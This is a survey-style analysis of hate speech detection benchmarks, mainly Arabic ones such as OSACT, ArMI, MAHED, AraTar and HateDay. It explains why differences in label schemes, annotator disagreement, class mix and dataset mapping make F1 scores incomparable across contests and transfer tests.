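| UPV | 92.0% | 42.3% |
| Always "not hate" | 89.3% | 13.5% |

The winner has the lowest accuracy of the four teams. Macro F1 was still the better choice for ranking them, but one class has two test tweets and another has only a handful, so the ranking depends partly on chance. The organisers could have reduced the role of chance by leaving the disability class out of the average and reporting it separately.

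### Why the best score fell from 90% to 72%

The best macro F1 was 90.2% at OffensEval in 2020 and 72.3% at MAHED in 2025. Most of this difference must come from the task and the data rather than from worse detection, because similar models show the same drop. AraBERT scored 90.0% for offensive language at OSACT4, which used the OffensEval tweets. *CUET_Zahra_Duo@Mahed 2025* (Alam, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 69.5% at MAHED for a larger, later version of AraBERT, which is unlikely to be 20 points worse than the original at the same task.

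One obvious difference is the hope class. Alam and colleagues published their confusion matrix, which makes it possible to remove that class from the score:

| | Predicted hate | Predicted hope | Predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly hate (287) | 193 | 5 | 89 |
| Truly hope (422) | 4 | 280 | 138 |
| Truly neither (768) | 80 | 127 | 561 |

Of the 443 errors, 265 are confusions between "hope" and "neither", which have nothing to do with detecting hate. Merging those two classes raises macro F1 from 69% to 80% and accuracy from 70% to 88%, even though the system's predictions are the same.

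The MAHED system's F1 for the hate class alone is 0.68, almost the same as the OSACT5 winner's 0.69, although their official scores were 69.5% and 83.1%. The two systems may still differ in how well they find hate, because hate made up 19% of the MAHED test set but only 11% of the OSACT5 test set, and a larger share makes a high F1 easier to reach.

The fall from 90% also compares different targets, because OffensEval tested detection of offensive language rather than hate speech. On the same tweets, the best credible score for hate speech in 2020 was 82.3%. The best at OSACT5 was 83.1%, and the merged MAHED score of 80% came from a system outside the top seven. These figures are not evidence of decline, and they can't measure progress because the tweets and definitions changed each time. For example, OSACT4 defined hate speech as attacks on a group, while OSACT5 also included attacks on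 individuals based on a group characteristic.

### Same labels, different data

Scores can differ widely even when contests use the same labels. OffensEval 2020 used the same two classes and the same metric in five languages, and one team, Galileo, ranked in the top three in every language:

| Language | Share of test set offensive | Galileo's macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 28% | 92.0 |
| Arabic | 20% | 89.9 |
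| Greek | 28% | 85.1 |
| Turkish | 20% | 82.6 |
| Danish | 12% | 80.2 |

The Arabic and Turkish test sets have the same share of offensive tweets, but Galileo scored seven points higher in Arabic. The difference could come from the language or from the data. The Arabic organisers kept only tweets with the "O … O …" pattern, which is common in direct insults. The Turkish organisers used no special method to find offensive tweets, so their sample may contain more varied and less obvious offence. Annotators also agreed more often on the Arabic tweets, with a kappa of 0.92 against 0.76 for the Turkish ones.

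Organisers sometimes read too much into score differences between contests. The best English system at OffensEval scored 0.83 in 2019 and 0.92 in 2020. The organisers, Zampieri and colleagues, suggest that a new training set of nine million automatically labelled tweets helped. But the test set was also new in 2020. Automatic classifiers picked out both offensive and normal tweets for it, and people checked only the ones picked as offensive. Tweets that existing classifiers could label easily were probably easy for the contestants' systems too. The winning team also used only the text of the new training tweets, not their labels.

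Mulki and Ghanem compare the 66.5% score for classifying forms of misogyny in Arabic with scores of 40–50% in English, Spanish and Italian contests. Those contests used different tweets, so the higher score doesn't show that misogyny is easier to classify in Arabic.

### Scores published after the contest

Later researchers can compare a new system with a contest's entrants if they use the same test tweets and the same metric. For instance, Althobaiti's scores on the emoji collection would have placed third or fourth in each OSACT5 task. The test labels were still hidden at the time, so they could not influence the choice of model.

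That protection ends when the organisers release the labels. A researcher can then try many versions of a system on the test set and publish the best result. If ten equally good versions had scores that varied randomly by about one point, the best would on average appear 1.5 points better than it was. That is more than the gap between first and second place in each of the three OSACT5 tasks.

Shared tasks limit this problem but don't eliminate it. OSACT4 and OSACT5 both allowed each team up to ten runs on the test set, and 17 teams made 142 submissions for offensive language in OSACT5. If teams could see the score of each run, they could choose the highest-scoring one as their official entry.

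The hidden test labels may also be available elsewhere. ArMI took its Levantine tweets from Mulki and Ghanem's earlier dataset, and MAHED combined three existing datasets. Teams with access to the originals could have trained on some of the test items, even unintentionally. Newer language models might also have been trained on the labels of any public dataset.

Papers sometimes also quote a development score as though it were a contest result. The AraBERT system of Magnossão de Paula and colleagues scored 58.2% for classifying the type of hate on the development tweets, but 42.3% on the test tweets. Comparing the first figure with the official results would wrongly put the system more than five points ahead of the winner.

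### Why organisers keep changing the labels

The organisers mostly had good reasons for introducing new labels. OffensEval used one scheme across five languages because Zampieri and colleagues wanted more consistent datasets. OSACT4 kept the Arabic tweets and added a harder task on hate speech. OSACT5 extended the scheme to types of hate. Its organisers merged race, ethnicity and nationality to make the task easier, and left out other types because they found none in the data. They also counted sports affiliation as ideology.

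Mulki and Ghanem organised ArMI because no one had held a shared task on misogyny in Arabic. They took most of their classes from earlier work on online misogyny but added "damning", for prayers that God will curse or harm women, because this form of abuse draws on Arabic culture. The 836 tweets in that class would have had no obvious place in a scheme copied from English.

At MAHED, Zaghouani and colleagues argued that hope should have its own class because this could help moderators recognise constructive posts, and because systems might otherwise confuse hope with general positivity. They also acknowledged that dividing speech into hope and hate oversimplifies the range between helpful and harmful speech.

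Each change made the new contest more useful for its own purpose but harder to compare with earlier ones. The organisers could have allowed some comparison by also scoring entrants on an old test set, or by running a previous winner on the new one. ArMI came closest to this by including a 2018 misogyny detector among its baselines. OSACT5's only baseline always predicted the most common class, although its organisers had helped run OSACT4 two years earlier and described the new contest as an extension of it.

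The Arabic contests of 2026 have moved further from tweets. ArabicNLP's *ArGuard* (2026) covers hateful memes and harmful requests to chatbots, and each track has a two-class decision followed by finer categories. ArabicNLP's *Task A (Task 1)* (2026) describes the meme track, in which systems receive the image and its extracted text, decide whether the meme is hateful and then identify the category of hate. OSACT7's *Workshop Description* lists five contests for 2026, and the topics in OSACT7's *Call for Participation* include politeness, sentiment and humour but not hate speech. OSACT therefore has no new hate speech scores to compare with those from 2020 and 2022.

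## Re-annotation studies: whether labels with the same name mean the same thing

Re-annotation studies can show whether "hate" or "offensive" means the same thing in two datasets, which shared tasks can't do because each contest has only one set of labels. Researchers give labeled texts to new annotators under another definition and count how many labels change. If the texts, predictions and number of classes stay the same, any change in a system's score must come from the labels.

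Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) relabelled the English tweets from OffensEval 2019 in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*. The contest's organisers had counted a tweet as offensive if it contained profanity or a targeted insult. Caselli and colleagues labelled whether it was abusive, meaning that the writer used hurtful language to insult or offend a person or group. A friendly message containing a swear word is offensive under the contest's definition but not abusive under theirs. They also counted tweets as not abusive if no one could interpret them without context.

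Of the 4,640 offensive tweets, 1,713 (37%) did not meet the new definition of abusive. None of the 9,460 other tweets were relabeled as abusive, probably because the annotators reread only the offensive ones. If so, the study could not have found tweets that only the new definition would include.

The paper's results also show what the new labels do to a score. One of the systems was a simple program that flagged any tweet containing one of 861 strongly offensive words. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged 213 of the 860 test tweets under both sets of labels:

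| | Offensive | Abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Test tweets with this label | 240 | 178 |
| Flagged tweets with this label | 134 | 92 |
| F1 for this class | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Macro F1 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

The program's macro F1 fell by more than six points, although the tweets, the predictions and the class count stayed the same. A perfect detector of offensive tweets would have a macro F1 of only 0.90 on the abuse labels.

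### The same definition with new annotators

When a dataset is re-annotated under a new definition, the annotators are usually new too, and they might have changed some labels even under the old definition. One way to separate the effect of the definition from that of the annotators is to vary only the definition. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Roß, Rist and colleagues had two groups of internet users judge potentially hateful messages, and showed a definition to only one group.

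Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Harmful Language Datasets*, had crowd workers relabel texts from Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia under five definitions: toxic, abusive, offensive, hateful, and any of the four. They trained BERT classifiers on the original labels and compared the classifiers' accuracy on the old and new labels, but they don't report how many labels changed.

For one collection of tweets, the new labels followed the original definition of hate speech. A classifier trained on that collection was 82% accurate on the original labels but only 64% accurate on the new ones. If both tests used the same texts, at least 18% of the labels must have changed even though the definition had not. For Wikipedia comments relabelled for toxicity, probably also under the original definition, accuracy rose from 74% to 85%. The paper is unclear about whether annotators applied every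 definition to the same texts, so differences between the texts may explain part of these changes.

Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, kept the definition because they suspected errors in a test set of 1,592 comments from German newspaper sites. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify every comment, and its answers differed from 313 of the existing labels. Three annotators then independently relabelled those comments under the original guidelines. The majority vote changed 201 labels (13% of the test set), 137 to hate speech and 64 to not hate speech. But 94 of these changes were decided by two votes to one, so many of the new labels are disputable too.

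The F1 score of OpenAI's Moderation API, a ready-made filter for harmful text, rose from 0.49 to 0.60. The API flagged about 620 comments in both tests, so nearly all of the gain probably came from the change in labels.

GPT-4o's own gain is harder to interpret. Annotators reviewed only the labels that differed from its answers, so every change made its original answer correct. Weber and colleagues warn that this may favour it. Its original answers would have scored about 0.87 on the new labels, up from 0.59 on the old ones. But the published score on the new labels is 0.75, so GPT-4o must have answered many comments differently when Weber and colleagues repeated the test.

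### AraTar: relabelling Arabic datasets under one scheme

*AraTar* (Alghamdi, Benkhedda and colleagues, 2024) relabelled hateful tweets from existing Arabic datasets under a single scheme. The sources included the collection of Alsafari and colleagues, the emoji collection, L-HSAB and the tweets of Al-Hassan and Al-Dossari. Annotators could give each tweet one or more types of hate (religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or "undefined") and name the target, such as Islam, Qataris or women. About 7% of the hateful tweets received more than one type, which most of the original schemes didn't allow.

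Three trained volunteers labelled the same 1,541 tweets and agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.99 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). They divided the other 3,594 tweets among themselves, so only one person labelled each of those.

The annotators relabelled only 81 of the roughly 5,135 tweets as clean. This suggests that tweets labelled hateful in one Arabic dataset usually count as hateful under another team's definition. But the annotators probably knew that every tweet already had a hate label, which may have made them reluctant to reject it. They also didn't reread the tweets labelled normal or abusive in the source datasets, so the study can't show how many of those would count as hate under the new scheme. Alghamdi and colleagues also don't report how often the type of hate changed.

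The shares of changed labels in these studies are not comparable, because each team reread a different selection of texts:

| Study | Texts reread | Definition | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caselli and colleagues | 4,640 offensive tweets | new | 1,713 (37%) |
| Alghamdi and colleagues | about 5,135 hateful tweets | one scheme for several datasets | 81 to clean (2%) |
| Weber and colleagues | 313 comments on which GPT-4o disagreed | unchanged | 201 (64%) |

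To complete AraTar, Alghamdi and colleagues added 6,124 tweets from the emoji collection as clean, without annotating them again. Some had been labelled "offensive" in that collection, so "clean" in AraTar includes insults that Alsafari and colleagues would have put in a separate class. The added tweets may also make the task easier. Nearly all the clean tweets come from the emoji collection, but at least seven in ten of the hateful ones come from elsewhere, so a classifier could score higher by recognising a source's dialect or topics instead of hate.

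The best system for identifying the type of hate, a version of AraBERT trained on tweets, had a macro F1 of 77.5% and a micro F1 of 84.5%. Micro F1 adds up the correct, predicted and actual labels of all classes before applying the F1 formula, so common classes count for more. Alghamdi and colleagues also trained and tested the same model on two of their sources. All three tests had six classes, because they left disability out of the emoji collection:

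| | AraTar | Alsafari and colleagues | Emoji collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for religious hate | 86.2 | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| F1 for gender hate | 76.3 | 76.6 | 64.2 |
| F1 for clean or not hate | 91.8 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| Micro F1 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| Macro F1 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 37.5 |

The emoji collection has the highest micro F1 and by far the lowest macro F1. Its score of zero for religious hate is unsurprising, given how few such tweets it has. Its score for gender hate, 12 points lower than the Alsafari collection's, is harder to explain. The emoji collection has nearly twice as many tweets of gender hate, and they make up a similar share of the whole (5% against 7% in the Alsafari collection). The tweets may be harder to classify, or the two teams may have understood gender hate differently. Having each team relabel a sample of the other's tweets could show which explanation is right.

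In AraTar, F1 was only 52% for undefined hate, the class for hate that fits no other type. Without that class, the macro F1 would be 82.6%, almost the same as on the Alsafari tweets. In a separate task, the model named the target from 17 classes, with a micro F1 of 85.0% and a macro F1 of 73.2%.

### Comparing classes by their vocabulary

Relabelling thousands of texts is slow, so Fortuna and colleagues compared the classes of their six English datasets automatically. They used word embeddings to represent each message as the average of its word vectors, and each class as the average of its message vectors. Classes with similar vocabulary end up close together.

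Some classes with similar names were far apart. "Toxicity" in a set of Wikipedia comments wasn't close to "aggression" in a set of Facebook posts, though both are umbrella terms for hostile language. Hate speech in one Twitter dataset was close to hate speech in a second but further from that in a third, whose hate class consists only of racism and sexism.

Some classes with different names were similar. The "sexism" class of one Twitter dataset was more similar to toxicity on Wikipedia than to "misogyny" in another Twitter dataset. The "racism" class was very similar to aggression on Facebook.

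These distances are weaker evidence about definitions than re-annotation, because vocabulary also depends on the topic and the platform. Two teams could use identical definitions and still get distant classes if one collected tweets about migrants and the other tweets about women. Nearby classes can also have different boundaries, since the same insult may be used hatefully in one message and quoted in another.

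Fortuna and colleagues also found contradictions within a single dataset. In the Wikipedia comments, insults, threats, obscenity and identity hate are supposed to be kinds of toxicity. But 317 comments are labelled "obscene" but not "toxic", and 54 are labelled "identity hate" but not "toxic".

### When annotators disagree under the same instructions

Labels can also differ because people read the same instructions differently. In *ArMIS*, Almanea and Poesio (2022) had three people label 964 Arabic tweets as misogynistic or not. A woman who described her religious beliefs as liberal labeled 311 as misogynistic, a woman with moderate beliefs labeled 448, and a conservative man labeled 424.

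The published counts and kappa values make it possible to estimate what F1 one annotator would get if another's labels were the truth:

| Annotators | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and moderate | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Moderate and conservative | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.44 | 0.72 |

By the same estimate, all three agreed on about two thirds of the tweets.

Almanea and Poesio attribute the differences mainly to religious beliefs rather than gender. Three annotators are too few to show this, because only one person holds each set of beliefs. They therefore asked 32 others to label 11 controversial tweets, and again found a relationship with beliefs but not with gender. However, the original liberal annotator had found the fewest misogynistic tweets, while liberals in the larger group chose that label most often (80% of the time, against 72% for moderates and 39% for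 conservatives). Only five of the 32 were liberal and three conservative, and the statistical test treated each person's 11 answers as independent. The results are good evidence that people disagree about misogyny, but weak evidence about how religious beliefs affect their judgement.

### What agreement figures measure

Annotators agreed much more on other Arabic datasets. Alpha was 0.99 for AraTar and 0.83 for Mulki and Ghanem's Levantine tweets about women, and kappa was 0.92 for the Arabic tweets at OffensEval. These figures measure how consistently a project's annotators applied its rules, not whether another project's annotators would choose the same labels. For example, OSACT4's definition of hate speech includes sport, so its annotators could all label an insult to a football club's supporters as hate speech, while annotators using the six-class scheme of Alsafari and colleagues could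 all label it offensive. Both projects would have perfect agreement on such tweets despite labeling them differently.

Training can produce high agreement. When three annotators tried out Caselli and colleagues' guidelines on 100 tweets, all three agreed on 63, and kappa was 0.61. They discussed their disagreements, labelled the same tweets again and reached a kappa of 0.86, which probably overstates how well they would agree on new tweets. The discussion also overturned some of the original majority decisions, so another group might have settled on different labels.

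Selecting annotators or texts can raise agreement too. Many projects, including the emoji collection, reject crowd workers who fail hidden test questions. This removes careless workers, but it can also remove people with a different view of hate speech. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) reports that the political leanings, personality and sexist attitudes of 109 annotators affected how often they matched expert labels. Projects can also drop disputed texts. Mulki and Ghanem's annotators gave 53 tweets three conflicting labels, and these tweets apparently aren't in the final dataset.

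Almanea and Poesio suggest that agreement is high when annotators share biases. If so, low agreement may reflect a more varied group of annotators rather than worse work.

### How wrong labels limit F1

Wrong labels in a test set lower the F1 score of even a perfect classifier. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets are hateful, and annotators mislabel 20 of those as normal and 20 normal tweets as hateful. Only 4% of the labels are wrong, but a perfect classifier would have an F1 of 0.80 for hate. With 500 hateful tweets and the same 40 errors, its F1 would be 0.96. The same number of label errors therefore lowers F1 more when hate is rare, as it is in most Arabic datasets.

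A system that reproduced Weber and colleagues' revised labels exactly would have an F1 of only about 0.73 on the original ones. On such a test set, a system can gain a point of F1 by matching a few mistaken labels.

Agreement between annotators isn't a strict upper limit on a system's score. The majority label is usually more stable than one person's judgement, so a system can match it better than two annotators match each other. In the ArMIS data, each annotator agreed with the majority on an estimated 86–92% of tweets, partly because their own vote counted towards it. A system can also learn its annotators' habits. If they consistently label a certain joke as hate speech, a classifier trained on their labels can do the same and score well, while one trained on another dataset loses points for the same tweets. Neither classifier can learn random errors, so these limit both scores.

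### Disagreement as error or as information

Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting labels. One approach treats disagreement as an error and tries to fix it with clearer rules, better training or an expert's decision. Weber and colleagues took this approach, and there is a practical case for it, since a moderator has to either delete a comment or leave it up. Some disagreements simply come from missing context. When four annotators reread 91 of the German comments, each marked between 18 and 45 as impossible to judge accurately without more context.

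Almanea and Poesio argue that disagreement about misogyny shows how different people see it, and that datasets should keep every annotator's label. In *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web*, Balayn, Yang and colleagues (2021) likewise say that using disagreement to judge the quality of subjective labels is a source of bias.

Keeping all the labels changes both training and scoring. If two of three annotators call a tweet misogynistic, a system can learn a probability of 0.67 instead of a simple yes. Almanea and Poesio compared this with two other methods. They scored each one against the majority label and by cross-entropy, which penalises a system for giving a low probability to an answer that annotators chose:

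| Training method | Accuracy against the majority | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on the annotators' shares of votes | 77.8% | 0.59 |
| One model trained on majority labels | 76.9% | 0.91 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 78.0% | 3.66 |

The separate models ranked first on accuracy but last on cross-entropy, probably because they often agreed with one another and left almost no probability for the other answer. They ranked first again on a different measure of the distance between probabilities. The accuracy differences are too small to matter on a test set of 145 tweets, but the choice between one true label and several clearly affects which method looks best.

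Neither view suits every disagreement. More context can settle whether a message is a threat or a joke between friends, but it won't necessarily make a liberal and a conservative agree about a remark on women's role. Ordinary F1 gives a tweet labelled by a two-to-one vote the same weight as one labelled unanimously, so two systems can have the same score even if one misses only disputed tweets and the other misses hate that every annotator recognised.

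## Transfer tests: one system scored on several datasets

In a transfer test, researchers train a system on one dataset and score it on another. The system stays the same, so any change in its score has to come from the second dataset's labels, tweets or mix of classes. If a system scores 90% on the first dataset and 60% on the second, its score on either one is a poor guide to its performance on the other.

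### Mapping one label scheme onto another

A system trained to separate hateful, abusive and normal tweets cannot predict the class "religious hate". Before scoring it on a dataset with that class, researchers have to map one label scheme onto the other, usually by merging classes until two remain.

Some mappings between label schemes don't change what any label means. For example, Alsafari and colleagues' six-class scheme has four kinds of hate, plus offensive and clean tweets. A researcher can merge the four kinds into "hate" and the other two classes into "not hate".

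Other mappings distort the labels. The two-class version of L-HSAB merges 468 hateful tweets with 1,728 abusive ones, which is reasonable for a test of offensive language. But only 21% of the merged tweets are hateful under the original labels. If a researcher treated the whole merged class as hate speech, a detector that found exactly the hateful tweets would have an F1 of 0.35.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, mapped the labels of 13 datasets to "hate" and "not hate", keeping only English tweets and removing near-duplicates. Where a dataset labelled offensive tweets by their target, they counted offence against a group as hate speech, assuming that it usually concerns a protected characteristic. That rule would also count an insult to a football club's supporters as hate speech.

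Antypas and Camacho-Collados also seem to have treated ordinary insults differently from one dataset to the next. Offense contains the OffensEval 2019 tweets, 9,460 of which were originally labeled not offensive. After the mapping, 12,547 tweets are "not hate", so that class must include about 3,000 offensive tweets. AHSD originally had the classes hateful, offensive, and neither. Most of its tweets are missing after the mapping, apparently because the researchers left out the offensive ones. A system tested on Offense has to distinguish hate speech from insults, while one tested on AHSD only has to distinguish it from harmless tweets.

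| Dataset | Original tweets | Tweets after mapping | Share hateful after mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offense | 14,100 | 13,689 | 8% |
| AHSD | 24,783 | 5,451 | 25% |
| LSC (abusive behaviour) | 80,000 | 2,156 | 41% |
| DEAP (prejudice against East Asians) | 20,000 | 3,832 | 97% |

Deleted tweets explain only part of the losses. LSC and two other datasets consisted of tweet IDs, and about 10,000 of their tweets were no longer available.

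### One system on twelve English test sets

Antypas and Camacho-Collados trained four language models and a support vector machine on each dataset separately and on all of them together. They calculated macro F1 on only 12 test sets because one of the 13 datasets had no "not hate" tweets. The table shows half of the results for TimeLMs, the model with the best average, which is adapted to Twitter. AYR, a collection of sexist and racist tweets, was the best single dataset for training TimeLMs.

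| Test set | Share hateful | Trained on AYR | Trained on all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AYR | 24% | 87.7 | 87.2 |
| AHSD | 25% | 80.7 | 89.4 |
| CMS (sexism) | 10% | 63.5 | 79.7 |
| HatE (hate against immigrants and women) | 41% | 61.0 | 54.2 |
| Offense | 8% | 52.5 | 56.9 |
| DEAP | 97% | 9.8 | 68.0 |
| Average of all 12 | | 61.0 | 70.7 |

Even after training on every dataset, the same system scored from 54% to 89%, depending on the test dataset. If separate papers had reported these results under different system names, readers would have thought one system excellent and another poor.

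Antypas and Camacho-Collados call DEAP the most challenging test set and suggest that its topic, prejudice during the COVID-19 pandemic, was missing from the other data. Its mix of classes also affects scores. A classifier that detects 30% of hateful tweets and correctly labels 90% of the others would have a macro F1 of about 0.26 on DEAP but 0.60 on HateX, another test set, where 31% of tweets are hateful. A program that labelled every tweet hateful would score 0.49 on DEAP.

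Training on all the datasets raised every language model's average score by about 10 points over training on its best single dataset. To test whether variety helped as well as size, Antypas and Camacho-Collados also trained each model on a sample of the combined data that was the same size as its best single dataset. BERTweet, another model for tweets, averaged 68.6% with the sample and 58.3% with the single dataset. The other three language models gained only three or four points. The samples also contained equal numbers of hateful and other tweets, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

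The combined data included training tweets from every dataset in the test, so these systems could learn each dataset's topics and labelling habits. A fairer test of transfer used 171 new tweets labelled by an expert. The language model RoBERTa scored 56.2% on these tweets after training on 58,213 tweets and 78.3% after training on a sample of 1,146. Only 20 of the new tweets were hateful, so a few predictions could account for much of the difference.

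Mapping finer classes is harder still. The datasets had 44 categories of hate between them, one with only four tweets. Antypas and Camacho-Collados reduced these to six, plus "not hate", and put ethnicity and immigration together under racism. TimeLMs had a macro F1 of 71.6% when trained on all the data and 35.9% when trained only on HateX. For racism, its F1 fell from 72.9% to 16.5%. Almost half of the racism class came from DEAP, so the system trained on HateX may have failed mainly because its training data had few tweets about East Asians.

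Fortuna, Soler Company and Wanner (2021) found that models transferred better between datasets when classifying toxic, abusive and offensive language than when classifying hate speech (*How well do hate speech, toxicity, abusive and offensive language classification models …*). Certain words often mark those broader classes, whereas hate speech depends more on who is under attack. Fortuna and colleagues also found that how well a model transferred depended on the type of model and its score on the dataset it was trained on.

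*Anatomy of Hate Speech Datasets* (Guimarães, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2023) combines transfer tests with an analysis of the kinds of hate in each dataset. This is useful because readers can't tell from a transfer score alone whether two datasets differ in their definitions or in the groups attacked in their tweets.

### Finding the cause of a drop

Definitions, topics, dialects, dates and the prevalence of hate usually all differ between datasets. After training on CMS, BERTweet scored 87% on CMS but 52% on AYR, although both datasets cover sexism. The drop might come from different definitions or from different kinds of tweets. CMS includes tweets found with the phrase "call me sexist, but", while AYR came from a keyword search and also covers racism.

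Researchers can narrow down the cause of a poor result by scoring the original classes separately. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020), a classifier trained on toxic Wikipedia comments flagged 94% of the abusive tweets in another dataset. It did much worse on sexist and racist tweets, a weakness that a merged "harmful" class could have hidden.

The same experiment grouped texts by topic. In the group with explicitly offensive language, the classifier flagged all the abusive tweets and 99% of the hateful ones, but also 74% of the few normal ones. It had apparently learned to flag tweets that contain offensive words, which works well on any dataset where those words nearly always indicate abuse.

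Another approach is to keep the label scheme fixed and change the topic, as *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer* does with five topics. If a system then scores lower on a new topic, the drop can't be due to a different definition of hate speech. Researchers could isolate the effect of dates in a similar way by having the same annotators label tweets from two periods.

A high transfer score doesn't prove that two datasets share a definition. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* describes two English datasets where systems trained on one did well on the other, probably because the datasets' creators had used similar search terms. Scores can also be high because datasets share tweets. AraTar contains more than 6,000 tweets from the emoji collection, so a system trained on one and tested on the other could have seen many of the answers during training.

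### Combined Arabic datasets

Duwairi and colleagues combined ArHS with two datasets that they had re-annotated. Compared with ArHS alone, their best accuracy fell from 81% to 73% with two classes, from 74% to 67% with three, and from 73% to 65% with five. Adding the other tweets lowered accuracy by seven or eight points, about as much as going from two classes to five did on ArHS alone.

Re-annotation meant that no one had to guess how old labels correspond to new ones, so a poor mapping probably didn't cause the lower accuracy. The added tweets may have been harder to classify, or their mix of classes may have made high accuracy harder to reach. This also wasn't a strict transfer test, because the team trained the networks on the combined data before scoring them on it.

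arHateDetector (2023) pooled seven Arabic datasets and sorted the tweets into two classes. Pooling gives a system more varied tweets to learn from. But if the test tweets come from the same pool, one overall score combines results under several definitions of hate speech, and a system could do well on the largest dataset while failing on a smaller one. Separate scores for the seven datasets would show this.

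### A system for Levantine tweets that scored 90% on OSACT

One Arabic system seems to transfer almost perfectly. *Using Deep Learning Techniques to Detect Hate and Abusive Language* (Al-Jarrah, Al-Smadi and colleagues, 2024) describes an Arabic BERT system developed on L-HSAB, with the hateful and abusive tweets merged into one class. It scored 90.8% on L-HSAB and 90.2% on the offensive language task of the OSACT4 contest. The winning system in that contest, trained on OSACT tweets, scored 90.5%.

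Al-Jarrah and colleagues do not make clear whether they retrained their system. They write that they tested it on OSACT without further training, but they also describe running the same "pipeline" on a second dataset and say they wanted to test the model's architecture. That could mean they trained a new copy on the 7,000 OSACT training tweets with the same settings.

The published scores make retraining more likely. From the accuracy and average recall, the system must have labelled the 2,000 test tweets roughly like this:

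| | Predicted offensive | Predicted not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Truly offensive (402) | 331 | 71 |
| Truly not offensive (1,598) | 53 | 1,545 |

The system flagged about 384 tweets as offensive, close to the true number of 402. For L-HSAB, Al-Jarrah and colleagues had duplicated abusive tweets until they made up half of the training data. A system trained only on those data would probably have flagged too many OSACT tweets, since only a fifth of them are offensive. To nearly match the contest winner, it would also have had to handle other dialects and a different way of selecting tweets.

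If Al-Jarrah and colleagues did retrain the system, the 90.2% result shows that the same method works on two datasets, but not that a system trained on Levantine tweets can recognise offensive language elsewhere, or that both datasets were labelled by the same standard. They could test this by scoring the original L-HSAB system and a retrained copy on the same OSACT tweets.

Neither score measures hate speech detection in particular, although the paper's title mentions it. On L-HSAB, the system could have missed many of the hateful tweets and still scored well, because abusive tweets are almost four times as common.

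### Detectors on a random day of Twitter

Transfer tests can still overestimate how well a detector works in practice, because most dataset makers select tweets that are likely to be hateful. HateDay avoids this by sampling tweets at random from a single day. Tonneau and colleagues had three people label 20,000 tweets in each language, including Arabic, as hateful, offensive or neutral.

Tonneau and colleagues tested existing detectors on HateDay, on a sample of older research datasets and on HateCheck, a set of test cases for known difficulties in hate speech detection. The Arabic research data was a random tenth of a collection of 464,260 posts. One of the Arabic detectors was a version of MARBERT trained on Egyptian hate speech. They also tested Perspective, a widely used commercial filter, using its score for attacks on identity, and Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, two general language models with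 eight billion parameters each.

The measure was average precision. A detector ranks the texts from most to least likely to be hateful, and average precision is high if the hateful ones come near the top. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of texts that are hateful.

| Detector | Arabic research datasets | Arabic HateCheck | Arabic HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
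| Perspective | 18.7 | 89.6 | 10.2 |
| MARBERT, trained on Egyptian hate speech | 25.8 | 76.9 | 5.8 |
| dehateBERT, trained on Arabic | 16.4 | 83.1 | 1.6 |
| Aya 23 | 11.5 | 77.6 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 1.2 |

The MARBERT detector scored highest on the research datasets, but Perspective scored highest on HateDay. That reversal is uncertain because HateDay contains few hateful tweets. The 95% margins of error are 5.6 points for Perspective and 3.0 for MARBERT, so their ranges overlap.

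These percentages aren't comparable with the F1 scores in most Arabic papers, but Tonneau and colleagues also looked at precision and recall for the best detector in each language or country. The highest F1 for hate speech was 47%, on tweets from India, so none of their Arabic results can have been higher. The winner of OSACT5 had an F1 of about 69% for the hate class on selected tweets.

Much of this gap could come from the rarity of hate in random samples. If only 0.7% of tweets were hateful, as in HateDay on average, the OSACT5 winner's F1 would fall to about 27% with the same error rates. A detector can therefore score low on HateDay without having learned a different definition of hate speech, but a low score does mean that most of its flags would be wrong or that it would miss most hate speech.

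Definitions seem to matter in the Nigerian sample. A detector made for Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 30.9%, against 8.6% for Perspective. Tonneau and colleagues think this may be because the HateDay guidelines drew partly on the definition and instructions used for that detector's training data. The detector was also trained on Nigerian tweets, so exposure to local language may explain some of the lead.

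More training data didn't lead to better results across the languages. Arabic had far more labelled posts than French (464,260 against 18,071), but the best average precision was 10.2% for Arabic and 37.7% for French. Scores were higher where research datasets covered the same targets of hate as the random tweets, with a correlation of 0.76. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers just 12 languages and countries, and the share of hateful tweets also varied among them.

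The targets of hate also differ between Arabic datasets. Tonneau and colleagues found no political hate speech in HateDay's Arabic sample, whereas ideology and political affiliation were the most common targets in the tweets of Zaghouani and colleagues. The single day that HateDay covers may have had little political hate, or the two groups of annotators may have distinguished hate from political insult differently. If a detector were trained on the second dataset, much of the hate speech it learned from would be of a kind that HateDay's Arabic sample doesn't contain.

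### Language models and the prompt

General language models can classify tweets without training on a hate speech dataset. A researcher writes the classification question in a prompt, so in principle the same model can follow any label scheme. For example, the researcher can ask directly whether a tweet attacks a religion instead of mapping religious hate to "hate".

Tonneau and colleagues prompted Llama and Aya to classify each post as "hateful" or "non-hateful" without defining the terms. The annotators followed detailed guidelines, but the models had no instructions on whether insults to a political party counted as hateful.

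The way Tonneau and colleagues ranked the tweets probably lowered the models' measured performance too. They asked about each tweet three times and counted the "hateful" answers, so a tweet could receive only four different scores. The specialised detectors produce much finer scores, which makes it easier to rank the most clearly hateful tweets first. The results also come from small 2024 models, so they provide little evidence of how well current models detect Arabic hate speech.

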